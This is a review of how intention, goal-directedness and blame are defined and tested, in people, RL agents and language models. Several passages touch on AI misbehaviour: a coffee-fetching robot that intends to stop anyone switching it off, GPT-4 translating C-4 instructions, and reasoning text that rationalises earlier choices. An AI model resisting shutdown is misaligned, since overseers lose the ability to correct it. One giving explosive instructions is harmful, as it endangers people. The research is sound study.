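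Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, use what the observer already believes about people to infer intentions in trolley problems, because nobody can repeat the accident until its effects occur separately. They represent the agent's choice as an influence diagram, which is a causal model that also marks the agent's decisions and the outcomes it values. Their definition of intention is an earlier version of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. The agent intends the smallest set of foreseen outcomes whose removal from the diagram would change its best plan. In the loop case, the agent intends the trolley to hit the man but not to kill him.

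The definition covers whole plans as well as single actions. Suppose there is one person on the main track and five on the side track, but a second lever can divert the trolley from the side track onto an empty one. Pulling the first lever sends the trolley towards the five, which looks very wrong unless the person pulling it also intends to pull the second lever so that nobody dies. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect people to find the first pull permissible as part of this plan, but report no data on this case.

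To infer an agent's intentions, the model assigns probabilities to what the agent might want. There is a 10% chance that the agent wants to kill as many people as possible. Otherwise, there is a separate 5% chance for each track that the agent wants the people on it dead. The strength of each desire depends on the number of people, with some random variation. Because of this variation, an agent who wants everyone to live will still save one person instead of five with probability 1/6.

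The table shows how likely each kind of agent is to pull the lever, ignoring the model's small penalty for pulling it. "Five against one" means five people on the main track and one on the side track.

| What the agent wants | Prior | Pulls at five against one | Pulls at one against five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone to live | 0.81 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Main track to live, side track to die | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |
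| Everyone to die | 0.10 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Main track to die, side track to live | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an agent who pulled the lever intended to kill. It is about 8% if pulling the lever saved five people and killed one, and about 49% if it saved one and killed five.

If the one person saved is the agent's brother, the second figure falls to only about a 17% chance that the agent intended the five strangers' deaths, because love for his brother is a good alternative explanation for letting them die. The model gives a 55% chance that the agent follows a norm of valuing loved ones more, in which case a brother counts as much as 30 strangers.

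### From intentions to moral judgments

As Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) note, moral judgments of an action with good and bad effects can change dramatically depending on which effects the agent intended. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues predict these judgments by combining the probability *p* that the agent intended harm with the number of lives saved minus the number lost, *n*:

$$P(\text{permissible}) = 0.8 \times S(7(0.3 - p)) + 0.2 \times S(0.3n)$$

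Here *S*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)), the same logistic curve that Ramírez and Geffner use. The first term depends on intention and has four times the weight of the second. For five against one, *p* is 0.08 and *n* is 4, so the model predicts that about 81% of people will find pulling the lever permissible. For one against five, *p* is 0.49 and *n* is −4, and the prediction falls to about 22%.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on 100 people recruited online. They read stories in which a man called Hank diverts a trolley. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, and at least one track always had a single person on it. For each of the 11 combinations, participants said whether Hank's action was permissible, whether he did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order to save those on the main track. They also used a slider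 to show whether they thought he valued all lives equally or only those of loved ones.

People found the action more permissible when it saved more people and killed fewer. They judged Hank more harshly for killing his brother than for killing a stranger. In every combination, they thought he was more likely to have acted to save than to kill. But they suspected him most of wanting to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, and those of a simpler version with three adjustable parameters correlated at 0.95.

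These correlations are weaker evidence for the definition of intention than they look. The researchers fitted the model's parameters to the same 11 combinations. More importantly, all 11 used the ordinary side track, where hitting the people on it never helps to save anyone. The experiment therefore tests how people infer what Hank wants, but not whether they distinguish means from side effects as the model does. For evidence of that distinction, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues rely on the earlier finding that people judge the loop more harshly. The model predicts the direction of this difference but not its size. New judgments of the loop and footbridge cases, with different numbers of people on the tracks, would be a better test.

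### Does the intended outcome have to be the best one?

In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) objects to the last condition in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which requires an intended outcome to be the best one the agent thinks possible. Suppose a surgeon values a complete cure at 10, ten more years of life at 8 and the patient's death at 0. If he operates and the patient lives ten more years, the definition counterintuitively implies that he didn't intend this outcome, because a cure would have been better.

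Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the condition works best when the agent is nearly certain what will happen. When the best outcome is unlikely, they think "hopes" is often a better word than "intends". Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win $5 million but would also be happy to win $20,000. They suggest that a definition of hoping might include every reasonably good outcome, but they don't give a definition or say how good an outcome would have to be.

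Replacing "intends" with "hopes" would cause legal problems. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes an assassin who shoots at someone from so far away that he will probably miss. If he hits his victim, the law treats the killing as intentional, since otherwise people could attempt long shots without being punished. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition also counts the killing as intentional, because it requires only that the agent think the outcome possible. The difficulty arises only with outcomes that are good enough but not the best.

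Ashton also objects that the agent needs a utility for situations that make no sense. His main example, from the Law Commission, is a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. To test whether the man intends the payout, an observer has to know how much he would value a payout for a plane that never exploded. This is easy enough if he only cares about the money. If his utilities already assume that an insurer pays only after an explosion, it isn't clear what that value would mean.

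### Oblique intent

Courts need more than this definition, as the plane owner example also shows. Suppose he values the insurance money at 100, the passengers' deaths at −10 and an afternoon's shopping, his only alternative, at 1. Planting the bomb is worth 90. If the passengers were going to die anyway, going shopping would be worth −9, so he would still plant the bomb. He therefore doesn't intend to kill them by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also excludes side effects like these from its definition of intention.

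These definitions capture what lawyers call direct intent. Lawyers use "oblique intent" for side effects that the agent knows are almost certain. In England and Wales, a jury can find oblique intent to kill only if death or serious injury was a virtually certain result of what the defendant did and he realised this. The Law Commission has proposed a definition based on what the defendant knew would happen if he achieved his purpose.

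Ashton adds oblique intent to the formal definition. Given an outcome that the agent directly intends, it obliquely intends a separate effect if either of these probabilities, by its own beliefs, is above a threshold *C*:

$$P(\text{effect} \mid \text{action}) > C$$

$$P(\text{effect} \mid \text{action and intended outcome}) > C$$

The second condition is for plans that will probably fail. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably survive. But if the owner gets his money, it will be because the plane exploded and they died, so the low chance of an explosion doesn't excuse him.

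Neither condition involves how much the agent values the side effect, so oblique intent is easier for an observer to establish. If the farmer lays poison knowing that it will almost certainly kill the barn owls, he at least obliquely intends their deaths, whether he regrets them or doesn't care. The observer still has to find out whether he knew this.

As Ashton notes, the definition includes some trivial effects, so the plane owner obliquely intends not to go shopping. The definition also depends on the value of *C*, which Ashton leaves open. The courts' "virtual certainty" standard suggests a value close to 1. If *C* were 0.5, a driver who took a 60% risk of hitting someone would count as intending to hit them, although most people would call that reckless rather than intentional.

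Oblique intent doesn't distinguish the lever case from the footbridge case, because both bystanders know that a man will die and so obliquely intend his death. This is true of the footbridge case even if the observer uses separate variables for the hit and the death. Courts treat means as directly intended. In a 1960 case that Ashton cites, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official. By the same reasoning, the bystander on the footbridge directly intends the trolley to hit the man.

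The legal scholar J. C. Smith proposed an exception for an agent whose purpose is to prevent the result in question. His example is a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury but that the fire would kill the child. The exception doesn't cover the bystander at the lever, since she isn't trying to prevent the death of the man on the side track. Any excuse for her would have to come from outside the definition of intention. Ashton mentions two possible sources, the legal defence of necessity and the doctrine of double effect.

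Double effect doesn't excuse the plane owner. Even if the passengers' deaths are only a side effect, an insurance payout isn't important enough to justify them, so he fails Mangan's fourth condition. He is also to blame under oblique intent, which treats the deaths as intended. Someone using double effect can say that he didn't intend to kill the passengers but was still wrong to kill them. A court that requires intention for murder has to count the deaths as intended or convict him of something else.

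### Effects that the agent got wrong

All of these tests use the agent's own beliefs about what its action will cause. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study what happens when those beliefs are false. They don't define intention, but they model how an agent can cause an effect it neither intended nor foresaw, and when the agent is likely to discover the mistake.

In one example, a governor in colonial India considers offering a bounty for dead cobras. He expects people to hunt the snakes, and it doesn't occur to him that they might breed them. He expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, so he offers it. People breed cobras to collect the money, many of the snakes escape, and the actual utility is −5.

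His causal model doesn't allow the bounty to increase the number of cobras, so the increase fails Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's requirement that the agent think an intended outcome possible. He doesn't obliquely intend it either, because he gives it a probability of zero. Once he sees the cobras, he has to revise his beliefs, and his best action is to withdraw the bounty. If he kept paying it after learning about the breeding, an observer could no longer attribute the extra cobras to his ignorance.

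False beliefs can also last indefinitely. In another example, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun won't rise without it. They have never skipped the ritual, so they have never seen the sun rise without it. If they would rather stay in bed when the sun was going to rise anyway, then by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test they intend to make it rise, even though the ritual has no effect.

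An observer trying to infer what an agent foresaw should therefore look at what the agent could have learned from its earlier actions. The governor's first bounty gives him evidence about what a second would do. The tribe, however, learns no more from its thousandth ritual than from its first, because it would need to see a morning without the ritual.

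## Testing reinforcement-learning agents and language models for intent

An experimenter can give a computer program the same decision many times, change one fact and see whether the program chooses differently. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues use this method to test for intent in reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn rewards, and in language models.

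Their definition keeps Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's basic idea that an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good had it guaranteed the same outcome. For example, Alice intends to make her plants grow when she waters them, because she would be just as happy not to water them if they were going to grow anyway.

### Several reasons, and some luck

One outcome may not be enough to explain a choice, as with the would-be bomber on the side track. Alice also gives to charity, which helps people, impresses her friends, reduces her tax bill and puts her on a mailing list. Suppose the first three outcomes are worth 4 each to her, the mailing list is worth nothing and the donation costs her 5. Giving is then worth 7. If she were going to get one of the three benefits anyway, keeping her money would be worth 4, so she would still give. If she were going to get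 two anyway, keeping her money would be worth 8, so she wouldn't give. Any two of the benefits are therefore a smallest set that would remove her reason to give if she were going to get them anyway. Each benefit belongs to such a set, so by Ward and colleagues' definition she intends all three, but not the mailing list.

Luck requires a further refinement. Suppose a robot surgeon removes a brain tumour, and the patient has a 10% chance of surviving the operation and no chance without it. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, operating has an expected value of 1. Now suppose the patient would also survive without surgery in exactly those cases where surgery would have worked. Not operating would then have an expected value of 1 as well, so the robot intends the patient to survive in those cases. Guaranteeing the patient's death in the other 90% of cases would not raise the value of not operating.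 The robot therefore doesn't intend the death, even though its surgery may have caused it.

The full definition compares the agent's policy, its rule for what to do in each situation, with an alternative:

$$EU(\text{policy}) \le EU(\text{alternative, with outcomes } Y \text{ fixed in circumstances } W)$$

The outcomes in *Y* are fixed at the values they would have under the original policy, and no smaller *Y* or *W* may satisfy the condition.

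This also deals with Ashton's example of a surgeon who values a cure at 10, ten more years of life at 8 and death at 0. If the three results are equally likely and the patient will die without surgery, operating is worth 6 and not operating is worth 0. Not operating would be worth 3.3 if the patient were still cured in the cases where surgery would have cured them. It would be worth 6, the same as operating, if the patient also still gained the extra years in the cases where surgery would have provided them. The surgeon therefore intends both results, whereas under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition the surgeon intends only the cure.

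Under their definition, an agent can also count as intending something it can't influence. Ward and colleagues give the example of a video-recommending program that is rewarded for keeping people watching. If a viewer falls asleep with the app running, the program gets its reward whatever it recommended. Under the new definition, the program doesn't intend this, because an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in its own causal model.

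A test for intent has to use the agent's own model of the world because the agent may be wrong about the world. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model, the uncle and the pedestrian are different people, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

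The definition includes means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching the robot off before it has finished. It intends each of these steps because it could skip any step that was going to happen anyway. It can intend to stay switched on even if its designers never rewarded it for that.

### Replacing the agent's mind with its behaviour

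An observer usually can't inspect a program's utilities or its causal model, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural version of the definition. The observer changes the environment so that an outcome will happen whatever the program does. If the program then behaves differently, and no smaller change would have had this effect, it intended the outcome.

The two versions provably agree under two assumptions. The agent must choose the best policy in every altered environment, and it must depart from the alternative only when doing so is strictly better. The first assumption excludes agents like the farmer who always acts against his own preferences. Without the second, Alice might keep watering plants that didn't need it because no other option was better, and the observer would wrongly conclude that she had never cared whether they grew.

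The behavioural test alone is very easy to pass. A thermostat passes because it turns the heating off if the room is going to be warm anyway. Ward and colleagues accept that any system that adapts may count as having intent under their test, and they consider attributing intent more appropriate the more the system resembles a rational agent.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game where the player must reach a coin while avoiding enemies. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right end of the level. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on this version and then moved the coin. The agent ran past the coin to the end of the level. Another agent, trained with the coin in many places, went to wherever the coin was.

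Ward and colleagues apply their test to these results. The first agent still runs to the end of the level when the coin is right in front of it and practically guaranteed, so it wasn't running there just to get the coin. The second agent no longer heads for the end, so it did intend to get the coin. An observer could not have distinguished the two goals during training on the standard version, because the coin was at the end of the level.

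Ward and colleagues reinterpret earlier experiments and give no new measurements. They acknowledge that they couldn't check every smaller set of outcomes, which the full definition requires. The result rules out the coin as the first agent's only reason, but not as one of several.

### GPT-4 and the banana

For language models, the experimenter changes the prompt. Ward and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023 and has since superseded several times:

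| Original prompt | GPT-4's reply | Change to the prompt | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| User may be having a heart attack and asks about chewing aspirin | Call for emergency help and don't self-treat | An ambulance is on its way | Chew an aspirin, unless allergic |
| GPT-4 has to make the user say "banana", and the user asks about breakfast | Hints at a long yellow fruit | User suggests a banana | Agrees and stops hinting |
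| Same as above | Same as above | User suggests an apple | Keeps hinting |
| User wants French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, translated | Translates them | User already knows how to make C-4 | Refuses |

Under the behavioural test, GPT-4 intended the user to get emergency help and to say "banana", but not to say "apple". In another version, the prompt said that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at a fruit that monkeys like until the user said "monkey", then moved on to "banana". Under the test, getting the user to say "monkey" was therefore an intended means of getting them to say "banana".

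The test also implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may have been in Louis's position, translating the text without connecting it with C-4 until the user named the explosive, in which case it didn't intend to teach anyone to make C-4. Or it may have recognised the instructions from the start, and the new sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. If so, it may have intended to teach the user.

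A useful control prompt would name C-4 without guaranteeing that the user knows how to make it, for example by adding "I have never made C-4". If GPT-4 still refused, the likely cause would be the name of the explosive, not the user's knowledge. The apple is the control in the banana test, since it shows that GPT-4 doesn't drop its hints whenever the user mentions a fruit.

Each result is also a single transcript, and language models can answer the same prompt differently each time. A model that randomly refuses a request half the time will give different answers in half of all pairs of attempts. An experimenter who tried each prompt once could easily mistake the difference for intent. It would be better to run several wordings of each prompt many times and compare how often the behaviour changes.

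More trials wouldn't show whether the model believed the prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. It argues that this makes it hard to tell whether changing a prompt has changed a model's beliefs, started a role-play or given it a reason to mislead. GPT-4 may have recommended aspirin because it believed an ambulance was coming, or because people usually recommend it at that point in such a conversation.

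### A key without a door

Simple games avoid some of these problems, because the experimenter can change the situation itself and count the moves. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model received each maze as text and chose one step at a time. In one maze, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the model first had to collect a key, which it did in all 100 runs.

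The researchers then removed the door. This guaranteed that the way was open, as in Ward and colleagues' test, and made the key useless. The model now picked up the key in only 17% of runs, so it had mostly been collecting it to get through the door. But 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key.

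Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The 75% figure is less striking because only about 3% of moves in the maze without a door were inefficient, and some of those would have led towards the key by accident. Still, if the model pursued the key only to open a door, it should have stopped pursuing it when there was no door.

### Reading beliefs from inside the model

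Arghal and colleagues tested whether false beliefs explained gpt-oss-20b's wrong turns. They trained probes, small programs that use the model's internal activity to predict what is in each square. The probes identified about 75% of squares correctly before the model reasoned about its move and 60% afterwards.

On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the maze that the probes reconstructed. This suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, a wrong move can fit an inaccurate reconstruction by chance. Across all moves, the real maze explained the model's choices better than a single reconstructed maze did.

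Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked for cases in which a model acted against its own beliefs. They used probes to estimate the model's beliefs and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The gap is the value the model lost by not choosing the move that was best according to these estimates. Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 when it could reason first.

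These figures depend on a weak estimate of what the model values. The estimated values predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent gap must therefore come from the observer's errors. The clearest evidence is three examples in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway, so an observer who inferred its beliefs from those moves would get them wrong.

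Asking the model to write out its reasoning doesn't fully solve this. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move each time. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through. In 753 decisions where the text contained an explicit commitment, the preference almost always settled before the commitment, by a median of 523 tokens (pieces of text). The written reasoning may therefore partly justify a choice the model has already made. The same could be true of GPT-4's stated plan to get the user to say "monkey".

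### How goal-directed is a mouse?

Before testing which outcome a system intends, an observer might want to know whether it is pursuing anything at all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for how much a possible goal helps to predict a system's behaviour. They use the noisy-rational rule, choose the β that fits best and compare its predictions with random guessing. For a single decision with *n* options, the score is

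$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}[\ln P_{\beta}(\text{action})] - \ln \frac{1}{n}$$

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting rule gives that move a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

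MacDermott and colleagues tested the score on simulated agents in a small grid with a cliff along one side and gusts of wind. As they made an agent choose at random more often, its score fell towards zero. The score for the true goal also fell when they made the task easier by enlarging the rewarded area, even though the agents still chose optimally, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to reach it.

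### A high score can fit the wrong goal

When MacDermott and colleagues had their program search for the goal that best fitted the agents' behaviour in the easier tasks, the score stayed high. The agents had gone to the nearest rewarded squares, so they appeared to want only those. The program had therefore found strong evidence of a goal narrower than the agents' real one.

A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for getting it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that it would be easy to give such cases a minus sign. Distinguishing means from ends is harder. They prove that if the mouse can get the cheese only by reaching a certain square, it scores at least as high for reaching the square as for getting the cheese.

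The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of doing that thing, so measuring how strongly a language model aims to produce the text it writes would be pointless.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that such problems make an objective measure of goal-directedness impossible. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and an observer can always make a goal more specific. They conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system.

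Changing the environment can settle some of these questions. If the experimenter swaps the cheddar for brie and the mouse loses interest, it didn't want just any cheese. If she feeds the mouse first and it ignores the cheese, it probably wanted the cheese before because it was hungry. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions could separate an agent's true goals from others that merely fit its behavior. The experimenter will never run out of distinctions to test, as Rajcic and Søgaard point out, but she only needs to test those that would affect what she does about the mouse.

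They also doubt that an observer can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers given the networks' weights couldn't identify which task a network was trained on. This result is evidence against reading goals directly from weights, but it applies less to the work of Arghal and colleagues, who probed a single model's activity while it worked on a task.

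### Ability and effort

A system may fail because it isn't trying or because it isn't able to succeed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

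In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model's towers average 17 cm, so its score is 2/3. To estimate the 18 cm, the researchers ask the model only to measure a block, then simulate how well it would choose blocks with measurement errors as large as the ones it made.

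The tests covered eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks. Newer models have since replaced all eight. Most didn't make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before moving on.

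The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell short of what its abilities allowed.

A model with a low score may still be pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues measure only how hard it pursues the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may also have trained it to keep its answers short or finish promptly. A model that measures each block once might be making little effort to build the tower, or it might be trying hard to save time. To find out, an experimenter could guarantee that extra measurements wouldn't make the answer longer or later, and see whether the model takes more of them.

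### Whether behaviour is enough

Researchers still disagree about what it would mean for a machine to have intentions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that a well-known textbook on multi-agent systems calls attempts to define intention formally "the road to hell". *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition, which it describes as behavioural rather than mentalistic, meaning the definition makes no claim about a mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that large language models really have the intentionality people attribute to them.

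Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. Someone deciding whether to let a robot near the off switch needs to know whether it will interfere, and it is useful evidence if the robot's behaviour changes when staying on no longer helps it fetch coffee. Someone deciding whether to blame the robot may need more than that. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition of intent to "model-free" agents, which learn which actions earn rewards without learning to predict the consequences of those actions. On Duff's definition, an agent intends a result if it wants the result, believes its action might bring it about and acts because of that belief. A model-free agent arguably wants what it gets rewarded for, but it is a stretch to say that it believes its action will bring about the result,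 since it has no model of what its actions do.

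## The poisoned coffee: what the agent knew or should have known

Grace and a friend are visiting a chemical plant. Grace makes coffee and stirs a white powder into her friend's cup. In *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007) used stories like this to separate what an agent believes from what her action causes. Grace thinks the powder is sugar or thinks it is poison, and she may be right or wrong. *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia*, which reuses the story, describes the four versions:

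| What Grace believes | The powder is sugar | The powder is poison |
|---|---|---|
| It is sugar | Harmless act | Accident: her friend dies |
| It is poison | Failed attempt: her friend is fine | Intended harm: her friend dies |

Someone watching through the window would see Grace do the same thing in all four cases. The friend's health would soon show whether the coffee was poisoned (the column), but the observer would have to infer what Grace believed (the row).

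People condemned Grace for the failed attempt even though nobody was harmed. Young and colleagues scanned participants' brains and found that a region associated with thinking about other people's beliefs responded most strongly to failed attempts. That makes sense if people rely more on the agent's beliefs when there is no harm to judge, but a brain scan can't show how much weight they give to belief or harm.

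People usually respond more mildly to accidental harm than to deliberate harm. Young and Saxe (2011) give the example of a hunter who fires at a bird and hits his hunting partner. People generally forgive him, and the legal penalties are minimal. If he had aimed at his partner, they would want him punished.

### Wrongness and punishment

Forgiveness has limits, though. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) describes two friends, Hal and Peter, who drive home drunk from the same bar and skid on the same slick roads. Hal hits a tree and, in Massachusetts, can expect a $250 fine. Peter hits and kills a girl and faces two and a half to 15 years in prison. They seem to have behaved equally badly, but it would be strange to fine Peter $250 or imprison Hal for years.

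Cushman tested whether people judge wrongness and punishment differently. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding metal in a sculpture class while her partner holds it. She either wants to burn his hand or doesn't, and either thinks the heat will reach it or doesn't. He then either gets burned or happens to let go in time. Cushman wrote all eight versions of eight such stories and asked separate groups of 160 people to rate how wrong the behaviour was, how permissible it was, or how much blame or punishment the agent deserved. The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each factor explained.

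| Judgment | Belief | Desire | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The outcome hardly affected judgments of wrongness but explained about a fifth of the variation in blame and punishment. Belief mattered more than desire for all four kinds of judgment. As Cushman points out, it is wrong to serve a guest a cake you believe is poisonous, even if you don't want to hurt anyone. If you only hope the cake is poisonous and have no reason to think so, serving it isn't wrong.

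These percentages depend on the stories. If Jenny's welding could have killed her partner, the outcome would presumably have explained more of the variation. The stories also tell the reader exactly what Jenny believes, which observers in real life rarely know.

Cushman then changed the versions in which Jenny does no harm. Her partner still lets go in time, but he then picks up another piece of hot metal and burns himself. People thought Jenny deserved less blame and punishment in this case than when nobody got burned. This result suggests that if Grace stirs in sugar thinking it is poison, people will blame her less if her friend then dies from eating a bad oyster than if her friend goes home well.

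Cushman explains this by proposing two processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an action and examine the agent's state of mind. When Jenny's partner burns himself, the first process leads people to clear her. When nobody gets burned, there is no harm to trace, so people judge her mainly on her state of mind. On this account, judgments of wrongness should use only the second process and so shouldn't change. But they also became slightly more lenient, so the two processes may not be as separate as Cushman proposes.

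### Working out what Grace believed

If Grace used the powder in order to poison her friend, she must have believed it could poison someone. So evidence that an agent intended an effect is also evidence that she foresaw it. The reverse doesn't hold. Mao and Gratch point out that the riflemen in a firing squad foresee the prisoner's death but may not intend it.

An observer can also look at what information the agent had. In a story from Dungan and Young (2019), Paul is leaving a friend's house when the carbon monoxide detector sounds. He checks the back of it, turns it off and leaves. In one version, what he sees there makes him think the detector needs new batteries, and in the other, he learns from it that the detector is working properly. Someone who saw only Paul's movements couldn't tell the two versions apart, but someone who looked at the back of the detector might. Baker and colleagues'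 model uses the same kind of reasoning to infer which food trucks the student can see.

Conversation can reveal even more. If a technician tells Grace that the powder isn't sugar, and she answers him, she can hardly claim later that she had no idea. A remark is often better evidence of what the hearer knows than of what the speaker wants. If the farmhand mentions to the farmer that poisoned rats kill owls, the farmer has heard about the risk, whatever the farmhand's motive, but may not believe it. A question is evidence about the person who asks it, so if Grace asks whether the powder is sugar, she probably has doubts.

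Observers also assume that people know what nearly everyone knows. An adult who puts bleach in a cup of coffee will struggle to convince anyone that he thought it was safe, but people might believe a small child who said the same. What counts as obvious also depends on the place. White powder next to an office coffee machine is almost certainly sugar, but a visitor who finds white powder in a chemical plant has more reason to check.

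Precautions can provide strong evidence because they often make sense only if the agent sees a danger. Suppose the observer starts with a 1% probability that Grace thinks the powder is poison. She then puts on rubber gloves before touching it, which she would do with probability 0.8 if she thought it was poison and 0.01 if she thought it was sugar. By Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{thinks poison} \mid \text{gloves}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.01} = 0.45$$

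If she then stirs some of the powder into her own coffee and drinks it, the probability should fall sharply again.

A precaution can also count in the agent's favour. According to *Mens Rea in Moral Judgment and Criminal Law*, the sentence for an unintended harm can depend on how reckless the person was and what precautions they took. Grace's gloves don't count in her favour, because they protect only her. Asking a technician about the powder also suggests that she suspected something, but it makes her friend safer.

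People may also infer an agent's beliefs from the outcome, which Kupfer and colleagues (2026) call "backwards inference" in *Mental states*. Some of this inference is reasonable. If Grace's friend dies, the observer learns that the powder was poison, and people are more likely to think something is poison when it is. But the severity of his poisoning is very weak evidence of what Grace thought when she picked up the spoon.

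### Dividing responsibility

Once the observer has an estimate of what the agent believed, a formula can turn it into a degree of blame. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, begin with responsibility, which in their definition depends on what actually happened. If an action is a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

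where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action alone. If the action isn't a cause, its responsibility is 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result. But if five of them had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5, and any one of the other six could have changed it. So *k* is 5, and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate had won 6–5, each of the six who voted for the winner would have had a responsibility of 1. These numbers don't have to add up to 1, because they measure how close each vote came to being decisive, not each voter's share of a fixed total.

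The degree of blame is the responsibility that the agent should expect to have, given its beliefs before acting:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_{\text{situations}} P(\text{situation}) \times \text{responsibility in that situation}$$

Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One has live bullets, the others have blanks, and nobody knows who has which. They all fire, and the prisoner dies. The man with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But beforehand, each man thought there was a 1/10 chance that his shot would kill the prisoner, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10.

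In another example, Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and thinks four situations are equally likely:

- The bottle is already broken, so her responsibility is 0.
- Billy's rock hits it at the same moment as hers, so her responsibility is 1/2.
- Her rock hits it just before Billy's would have, so her responsibility is 1.
- Billy doesn't throw, so her responsibility is 1.

Her degree of blame is the average, 5/8. The third value is open to dispute because it is 1 only if we may suppose that Billy throws and misses, even though he is a perfect shot. If we rule out a miss, her responsibility in that situation and her degree of blame both fall to 1/2. As with the man on the footbridge, the answer depends partly on how the observer sets up the model.

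Responsibility and blame can differ completely. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has blanks has a responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 0, and the values are reversed if he is wrongly certain that he has the live bullets. If Grace is certain about the powder, her accident has the same values as the first case and her failed attempt has the same values as the second.

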